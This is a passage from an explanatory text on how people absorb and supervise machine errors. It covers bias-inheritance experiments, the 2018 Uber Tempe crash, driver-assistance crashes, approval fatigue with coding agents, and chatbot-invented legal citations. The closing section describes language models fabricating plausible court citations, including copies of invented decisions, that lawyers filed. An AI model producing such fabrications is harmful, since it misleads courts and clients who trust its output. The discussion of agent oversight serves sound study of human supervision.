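Another 50 people first did the task alone and showed no overall lean, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 trials in which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of the trials where the network disagreed with them. The share of "more sad" first answers also rose, from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they must have learned its lean from earlier trials.

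For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group did. New participants who worked with these answers developed no bias, and changed their own answer in only 11% of disagreements.

The network's bias was about three times as large as the human partners', so this comparison does not show that people learn more readily from a machine. Glickman and Sharot therefore tested two more groups, who were given false labels for the source of the answers. Participants who saw the network's answers but thought a person had given them reached 55.3% in the last block. Those who saw human answers but thought an AI had given them reached 54.6%. So both the size of the bias and the belief that it came from an AI contributed.

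Labelling a machine as an AI can reduce its influence. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a cooperation game with a person or a bot. The bots were better than people were at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partners knew they were bots. People may defer to a machine on tasks that seem to require accuracy but still be reluctant to cooperate with one.

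Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men, while men of all races make up 44% of financial managers in the United States. Participants chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before viewing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

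The second round of choices came straight after the images, so the experiment does not show that the change lasted. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. But an earlier experiment by another group, *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, found a similar effect with an AI that read emotions in a biased way. People's impressions of others moved towards the AI's estimates.

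### Why a network can exaggerate a small lean

A network trained to match as many labels as possible tends to give the most common answer for each kind of item. If people split 60 to 40 on an item, the network matches the most labels by giving the majority's answer every time.

Suppose 35% of the sets of faces are clearly sad, 35% are clearly happy and 30% are hard to judge. People always get the clear ones right but call 60% of the hard ones sad. The share of all sets that they and the network call sad is then

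People: 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 53%

Network: 0.35 + 0.30 × 1 = 65%

If half of the hard sets are really sad, the correct figure is 50%, so the bias has grown from three percentage points to 15. Exaggerating the bias helps the network match people's labels during training. By always answering "sad" on the hard sets, it agrees with 60% of those labels. If it copied people's 60–40 split at random, it would agree with only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

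The real participants made more mistakes than those in this example. Glickman and Sharot trained the network on four sets of labels to test whether such noise caused the exaggeration.

| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were correct | Lean towards "sad" in the labels | Lean towards "sad" in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
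| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last network answered "more sad" every time. Its training labels were random and couldn't be predicted from the faces, so always choosing the more common label was the best it could do. The same small skew did almost no harm when the labels were accurate, so a developer can't tell how skewed a network will be only by checking how skewed its labels are.

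A developer could avoid some of the exaggeration by having the network output a probability instead of a single label. In the example, it would output a 60% chance of "sad" for the hard sets, which passes on people's bias without enlarging it. Training on outcomes that don't depend on anyone's impression would be better. This is possible for cancers confirmed by biopsy, but much harder in hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

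### Whether the lean grows each time round

Glickman and Sharot write of a snowball effect, but their experiment went round the loop only once. It ended with the people who had worked with the network, and no further network learned from their answers. A rough calculation shows what further growth would depend on. Let h be people's lean, a the factor by which the network enlarges it, and k the share of the network's lean that the next group of people adopts. If that group has no lean of its own,

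next lean = k × a × h

The lean grows only if k × a is greater than 1. In the faces experiment, the network's lean of 15.3 points was about five times the initial lean of three points, so a was about 5. The participants' first answers leaned by an average of 6.4 points over the whole session, so k, the ratio of their lean to the network's, was about 0.4. Since k × a was about 2, the lean roughly doubled in one round, from three points to six. It could not keep doubling, because it reaches its maximum when the network always answers "sad".

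People learned less from the machine in another of the researchers' experiments, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One of the algorithms they worked with overstated this by about 25 points. Their own estimates rose by about two points, so k was only 0.08. When 50 other people worked with this algorithm for longer, their estimates rose by five points, which makes k about 0.2. At that value, a bias would die out unless the network multiplied it by more than five. A loop can therefore make a bias grow, depending on how noisy the labels are and how much people learn from the machine.

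The dots experiment also showed that people can learn to judge more accurately from a machine. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. Asking staff whether a tool has affected their judgement is therefore a poor way to find out.

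### Errors that remain after the machine has gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making a machine's errors when they go back to working alone. Participants looked at images of tissue samples and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type, with a 40 to 60 split between the two colours. People working alone found this type fairly easy to judge.

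The first experiment had 169 students. Those with the AI got an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two later online experiments, with about 200 people each, added a second phase.

| Order of work | Errors on critical samples, first phase | Errors on critical samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
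| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

Participants rejected most of the wrong advice, but those who had worked with the AI still made far more errors after it was removed. In the third experiment, even participants who had just done the task well on their own made as many errors as the others once the AI started advising them. In that experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed some of the AI's mistakes, so noticing them was not enough to prevent errors.

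Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the lasting errors. People may need time to start paying full attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI for telling healthy samples from diseased ones. Their data fit the second explanation better. The participants made almost no errors on most other samples, so they were not generally careless. The second phase also included new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI classified 74% of these samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 53% for people who had started alone. Inattention should have made their answers more random.

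In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings reduce the bias people acquire from AI. People acquired less bias when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements are equivalent. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the bias. But even with a warning, people who worked with the AI made more errors than people who worked without it.

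The follow-up used the same invented disease, and participants made their unaided decisions right after the assisted ones. These experiments therefore show that the bias persists after the advice stops, but not whether it would last overnight or through a week of feedback from real cases.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The applicants were all men, and their names and memberships indicated their race. Each scenario compared White applicants with Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants, and other people had rated their work histories as about equally good.

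The recommendations came from a simulated AI. In some scenarios it treated the groups equally, in some it had a moderate bias based on tests of real language models, and in others it always favoured one group. Participants chose White and other applicants at similar rates when they had no recommendations or when the AI treated the groups equally. When the AI favoured a group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. This happened whether the AI's preference matched common stereotypes about race and status or went against them, so prejudice alone cannot explain the effect.

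Because the applicants were about equally good, a participant who followed the AI never chose a clearly worse person. Using a recommendation to break a tie can seem sensible. The harm appears only over many decisions, when the ties keep going to the same group, so someone who reviewed the decisions one at a time would have found little to object to.

Wilson and colleagues report that participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were less affected by them, but still vulnerable in some conditions. When participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, they became 13% more likely to select applicants who did not fit the stereotypes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could use such tests in training. It also quotes one of the researchers, Aylin Caliskan,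 who does not want to put all the responsibility on users and says that developers must reduce the bias in their systems.

A German-language experiment found more resistance. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 people short profiles of applicants for two jobs, with scores that seemed to come from an algorithm. For half the participants, the Turkish applicants' scores were about 10% lower than those of equally qualified Germans. Participants could move each score up or down.

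People who saw the biased scores changed them more than people who saw fair scores, and on average their changes went against the bias. They lowered the scores of the matched German applicants by about 2.3 points more and raised those of the Turkish applicants by about 1.9 points more. This closed about four points of a gap of at most ten, so the average participant left more than half of the bias in place.

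Only 41% of participants who saw the biased scores said the algorithm favoured Germans. Even that figure may overstate how many detected the bias, because 12% of those who saw fair scores said the same. Those who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. Some may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without seeing the pattern. In a company, someone like this would improve a few decisions but not warn anyone that the software was biased.

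The experiment also tested selective adherence, the idea that people follow an algorithm more readily when its advice fits their prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had earlier found this for advice about members of a negatively stereotyped minority. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with how much participants changed the scores for each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant, and it was weak, with an absolute value of 0.16. People with more negative feelings were somewhat less likely to notice the bias, but their feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. The experiment therefore gives only slight evidence for selective adherence, although judges' selective overrides in bail cases suggest that it should not be ruled out.

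The two hiring experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, people's decisions leaned the way the algorithm did, but the tasks differed. The German participants could compare each score with a short list of qualifications and adjust it slightly, whereas participants in the American experiment had to choose between similar people. Wilson and colleagues note that the results of earlier studies also differ on whether people reduce or amplify an AI's bias, and some of this variation may come from how easily participants could see that the advice was wrong.

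### Harsh and lenient marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece with errors that were made easy to see. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

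| Average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark | Proposal from a colleague | Proposal from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Proposal three points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers who were shown a mark that was too harsh or too lenient corrected it too little, whether or not they thought it came from an AI. They corrected harsh marks even less when they thought an AI had proposed them. For these marks, after adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance between the final mark and the fair one by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks. Goulas and colleagues call the distance from the fair mark a "grading fairness gap", though it doesn't compare groups of students.

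This pattern could turn random errors into a systematic bias. Suppose an AI grader is too harsh as often as it is too lenient, so its errors cancel out on average. If teachers correct its lenient marks as well as they would a colleague's but leave more of its harsh ones in place, students will end up with lower marks than if a colleague had made the same mistakes.

It is less clear why the teachers deferred to the AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI was. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been partly justifying the mark they had chosen. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences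 between some of these groups were uncertain.

In the experiments reported in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer and accepted it more readily when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. If students react the same way, they are less likely to complain when an AI marks their work too harshly and the teacher misses the error.

We can learn little from the experiment about the harm of trusting AI too little, because every proposed mark was wrong and greater distrust could only have helped. With a mostly accurate grader, teachers who rejected its marks too readily would add errors of their own. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists lost some of the benefit of a good program by giving its predictions too little weight.

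### From short experiments to real workplaces

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and many participants were students or people paid to take part online. In all but a few cases, researchers designed the machine to be wrong in a particular way. This lets them measure the effect of a bias, but not how often real systems have one as large or as consistent. Participants also had little to lose from a mistake and might have been more careful in a real job.

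Professional training may protect people less than one would hope. The Greek teachers left about half of an obvious error in place, even though they were judging the kind of work they mark every week. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports on experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI sorted patients by how well they should respond to a treatment. Doctors were no better at noticing that the classification was wrong than lay participants had been in an earlier study.

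There is also a little evidence from real work. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues of a group of clinicians who unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used. A case study of one group cannot rule out other causes, but it suggests that people can absorb a model's rules during ordinary work.

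The main effects have held up in repeated tests, but mostly in tests by the teams that first found them. Glickman and Sharot replicated their results with the dots and the image generator, and Vicente and Matute found lasting errors in several experiments. There is much less evidence on complete loops in workplaces. Yasseri and colleagues separate established findings from proposed long-term consequences, and call for studies that follow people and machines over many rounds. These studies would have to measure how staff decide before they start using a tool, how they decide with and without it afterwards, and how the tool changes when its developer retrains it on their decisions.

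The measurements from before people start using the tool matter most because the tool may also change how they work without it, as in the colonoscopy study. In the Dane County bail trial, for example, a judge might have learned the tool's patterns from the cases with a risk assessment and applied them in the cases without one. This would make the two sets of decisions more alike, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect on the court.

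## The 2018 Tempe crash and the supervision of machines that rarely fail

Judges, hotline workers and teachers get advice from a machine and then decide. In a self-driving test car, the machine is already driving, and the person in the driver's seat has to notice its mistakes in time.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo SUV. It employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency.

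The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates the causes of accidents without assigning legal blame. The investigators used data from the car and video from a camera that faced Vasquez.

### The last six seconds

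The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. From then on, the software relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object and assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
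| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
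| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber's software used an object's past positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object. It then assumed that she was stationary or, once it had classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Classification errors passed into the path predictions because the part of the software that made them treated the latest label as correct.

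Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her that it was waiting. If the danger remained, the software braked hard only when braking at up to 7 metres per second squared could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

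A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows what this rule did. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

At Uber's limit: 19.3² / (2 × 7) = 27 metres

At the car's full braking power: 19.3² / (2 × 9) = 21 metres

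Full braking might just have stopped the car in time, if we ignore the moment brakes take to build up force. Uber's limit on braking made a stop impossible, and in that case the rules did not let the software brake hard even to soften the impact.

Vasquez could have prevented the crash. Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The car's video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds, but investigators found that the road was much better lit than it looks in the video. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road and 23 times in the last three minutes.

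### How Uber came to depend on one person

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results on a track with a dummy.

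Until autumn 2017, two people sat in each test car. One watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop about anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. A second person could have spotted a hazard and would have made it harder for the first to look at a phone. The NTSB describes the second operator as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities.

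Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. It therefore had reason to think the problem was common, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

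An invented example shows how the effects of such decisions multiply. Suppose the car's own emergency braking misses 20% of the hazards that the driving software fails to handle, the second operator misses 50% and the operator at the wheel misses 30%, all independently. Then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3% of the software's failures end in a crash. Without the braking and the second operator, 30% do. If the remaining operator also watches less carefully because she is alone and nobody checks on her, and now misses 60%, crashes become 20 times as common as with all three safeguards. A manager who assumed that removing the second operator would change nothing else would have expected crashes to double.

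Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement added to the report that Uber's managers had become complacent too. He believed they dropped the second operator partly because the tests were going so well. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that happened while Uber's cars were driving themselves.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had reversed most of these choices. It changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, kept an object's history when the label changed and put a second person back in the car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited its cars to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before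 the original moment of impact.

### Why people are poor at watching for rare failures

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, people watched the hand of a clock-like dial for an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that they detected fewer signals after about half an hour. A break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or prevented the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Uber relied heavily on instructions of this kind, such as a rule that operators keep their hands hovering over the wheel.

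Researchers still disagree about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a fall in people's sensitivity (d′ in the face-matching experiment) or from a stricter criterion for responding (c). Klein and Feltmate discuss another possibility, that people stop attending to the place where the signals appear. This is closest to what happened in Tempe, though Vasquez is not a clear case of vigilance decrement, because the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes since she last took control and she had been looking down since the start of the trip.

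People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short task. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers looking for hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn.

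Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, dispute how serious the tendency to miss rare targets is. They argue that people who hardly ever find a target get used to answering quickly, and that many of their misses are hasty answers they can correct if given the chance. This is encouraging for radiology, where readers can go back to an image, as the safety net in the German screening study prompted them to do. It is little reassurance for someone supervising a car, who has no time for a second look.

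Another cause is complacency. The NTSB, drawing on a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, defines it as paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. Complacency depends on what a person has come to expect from the machine, unlike a decline in vigilance, which can happen to someone watching a blank screen. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone who seldom checks a reliable machine may be dividing their attention sensibly, and is complacent only if they check less often than the risk justifies. At 44 mph on a city street, the risk justifies checking more often than every few seconds.

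Vasquez's experience with the car may also have led her to rely on it to alert her when she needed to take over. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was about to stop driving, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Whether a more reliable machine makes the pair safer

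As a machine improves, its supervisor has less reason to watch it and less practice in taking over. Without practice, people can lose the skill, as Bainbridge described in plant operators and the colonoscopy study may have found in doctors. This may suggest that a better machine can make the person and machine perform worse together.

By the formula for passed errors, the share of cases that go wrong is the machine's failure rate multiplied by the supervisor's conditional miss rate. Wolfe's figures come from visual search, not from driving, but they can illustrate how the two change together:

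Machine that fails in 50% of cases: 0.50 × 0.07 = 3.5%

Machine that fails in 1% of cases: 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%

The machine's failures have become 50 times rarer, but uncorrected failures only about 12 times rarer. The machine and supervisor together are still much safer than before. A supervisor who previously missed 7% of failures could at worst miss all of them, which would cancel out a 14-fold improvement in the machine. Any larger improvement must therefore make the pair safer.

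A company that plans as if the supervisor had not changed will underestimate the risk. If it measured a miss rate of 7% when failures were common, it would expect 0.01 × 0.07 = 0.07% of cases to go wrong with the new machine, but the true figure would be about four times as high. If the company uses the lower figure to justify higher speeds or fewer backstops, it can lose much of the benefit of the better machine. The calculation also treats all failures as equally hard to handle, but those that remain after years of improvement may be the strangest ones, which a supervisor with little practice would find hardest.

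### Who took the blame

Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She did not explain why, but she recommended that the police get an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

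Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The authorities believed she had been watching a talent show on her phone, but her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work phone, on which Uber's staff exchanged messages.

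In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to cases in which an operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

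Much of this applies to the Tempe crash. Uber chose the software's rules, removed the other safeguards and gave Vasquez a job that people are known to do badly. Her lawyer told the court that with one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

But a systems account can let individuals off too easily. Vasquez had more agency than Elish's argument requires, since she knew the rule about phones and, as the prosecutor put it, "had one job and one job only", which was to look at the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but her task was to watch without waiting for an alert. If a dull job and a careless employer were a full excuse, very few people who supervise machines would be responsible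 for their failures.

The NTSB faulted both Vasquez and Uber. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, probably while impaired by methamphetamine. Uber can be given more of the blame without excusing Vasquez. Elish's argument is stronger on the legal outcome, since the operator was the only one convicted of a crime. Her punishment may deter other operators from using their phones, but it does not make supervising the car easier for those who try to do it properly.

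### Driver assistance in ordinary cars

Many cars now on sale can steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. Owners of these cars have much the same task as Vasquez, without her three weeks of training. The NTSB had already found that overreliance on automation contributed to two Tesla crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

In April 2024 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covering 956 crashes. It concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that let them do so little. Foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled about two million cars the previous December to add more warnings, and the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the added warnings were enough.

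Ford's BlueCruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on some roads and uses a camera to check where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, a Ford travelling at more than 70 mph at night hit a stationary car, and neither the driver nor the car braked. Three people died. The cars' emergency braking probably could not have handled these situations, so here too preventing the crash depended on the driver.

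The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen and kept glancing away from the road. Ford's camera system did not stop this, because even a brief look at the road reset the timer for its warning. If such a system sounded a warning after five seconds without a look at the road, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and back for half a second would never hear it, despite watching the road only 11% of the time. The Philadelphia driver had probably been using a phone, and the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Ford's system did more than Uber, which hardly checked its operators' attention at all, but it measured something only loosely related to attention.

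The Philadelphia driver was also drunk and going 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB counts these among the causes but adds that Ford's system contributed by allowing the speed. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case still had no trial date in March 2026, Newsday reports. Ford said the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the NTSB's criticism, which is that the system worked as Ford had designed it.

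The NTSB called for federal performance standards, better detection of distraction and mandatory recording of crash data. Its investigations explain how supervision fails in particular crashes, but without such data, nobody can say whether drivers who use these systems crash more or less often than they otherwise would. The NTSB has also promoted automatic collision avoidance since 1995. Emergency braking is a better backstop than a human supervisor in one respect, because long uneventful periods do not make it less attentive.

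### Approving the actions of software agents

Programmers now supervise AI agents that write code, run commands and change files. One of the most widely used is Anthropic's Claude Code. By default, it asks the user for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

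Asking for approval solves one of the problems in the Tempe crash, because the agent waits for an answer and the user does not have to notice the danger in time. But harmful requests are still rare. If one in 200 is harmful, a user who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.5% of the time and catch none of the harmful ones. Each approval that turns out well also gives the user a reason to read the next request less carefully.

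In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people supervise the agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, Blockchain News reports. In the very longest sessions, the time the agent worked without stopping rose over three months from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces Anthropic's main findings. A typical stretch of work lasted only about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's summary, so most use did not involve long periods of monitoring.

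This looks like growing complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.) Anthropic attributes this to people stepping in when something needs correcting instead of reviewing every action. That may be a better use of their attention than clicking through hundreds of requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

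The two figures could also rise together for other reasons. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run, they can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it needs more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text, adds that some people may be changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

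These figures count how often people step in, not how many of the agent's harmful actions they stop, so none of them is a conditional miss rate. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching nearly every serious mistake or mostly correcting style. A company could learn more by mixing in harmless test requests that a careful user should refuse and counting how many its staff approve. This would also make bad requests less rare and give staff the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's observers.

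Some of a coding agent's mistakes are easy to undo, for instance when the user has kept an earlier version of a file. A person's attention matters most for those that aren't, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools to prevent certain kinds of damage. Like the emergency braking that Uber switched off, it works even when nobody is watching, but users have to configure it for each new capability.

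## Invented legal citations that reached court orders

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. An invented citation does harm only if other people accept it, whereas a coding agent's mistake can do damage as soon as a user approves it. The opposing side, the judge and sometimes an appeal court read what lawyers file, so several people have the chance to reject an invented citation. Most of these filings are public, so outsiders can often see where an error came in, who passed it on and who noticed it.

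In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, two New York lawyers for a client suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French researcher Damien Charlotin, the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations. The two lawyers then submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

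### How a program writes a citation with no case behind it

A chatbot runs on a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from the words so far. Legal citations follow a strict pattern of party names, volume, series of law reports, page and year. A model trained on thousands of them can reproduce this pattern without looking up a case, so it may cite one that doesn't exist. People call such inventions hallucinations, and the commentary *New sources of inaccuracy* describes them as errors by probabilistic systems that have no understanding of accuracy.

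The invented citation "Miller v. Miller, 288 Ga. 274 (702 SE2d 888) (2010)", from a Georgia divorce case, shows how plausible such citations can look. Divorce cases often have the same surname on both sides, and volume 288 of the Georgia Reports contains cases from 2010. The number "702 SE2d 888" belongs to a real case about somebody called Miller, but that case is a criminal appeal on a different page of the Georgia Reports.

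Before chatbots, a person who wrote down a volume and page number had usually seen the case or copied the reference from someone who had. A complete citation was fairly good evidence that somebody had checked it. A language model can produce a complete citation without checking anything, but many readers still trust it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the similar point that AI tools in general still encourage people to assume polished answers are correct.

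### Shahid v. Esaam

The Miller citation comes from a dispute between Nimat Shahid and her former husband, Sufyan Esaam. He filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified her by publication, meaning through a public notice. The court granted the divorce that July. She had moved to Texas after they separated. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her.

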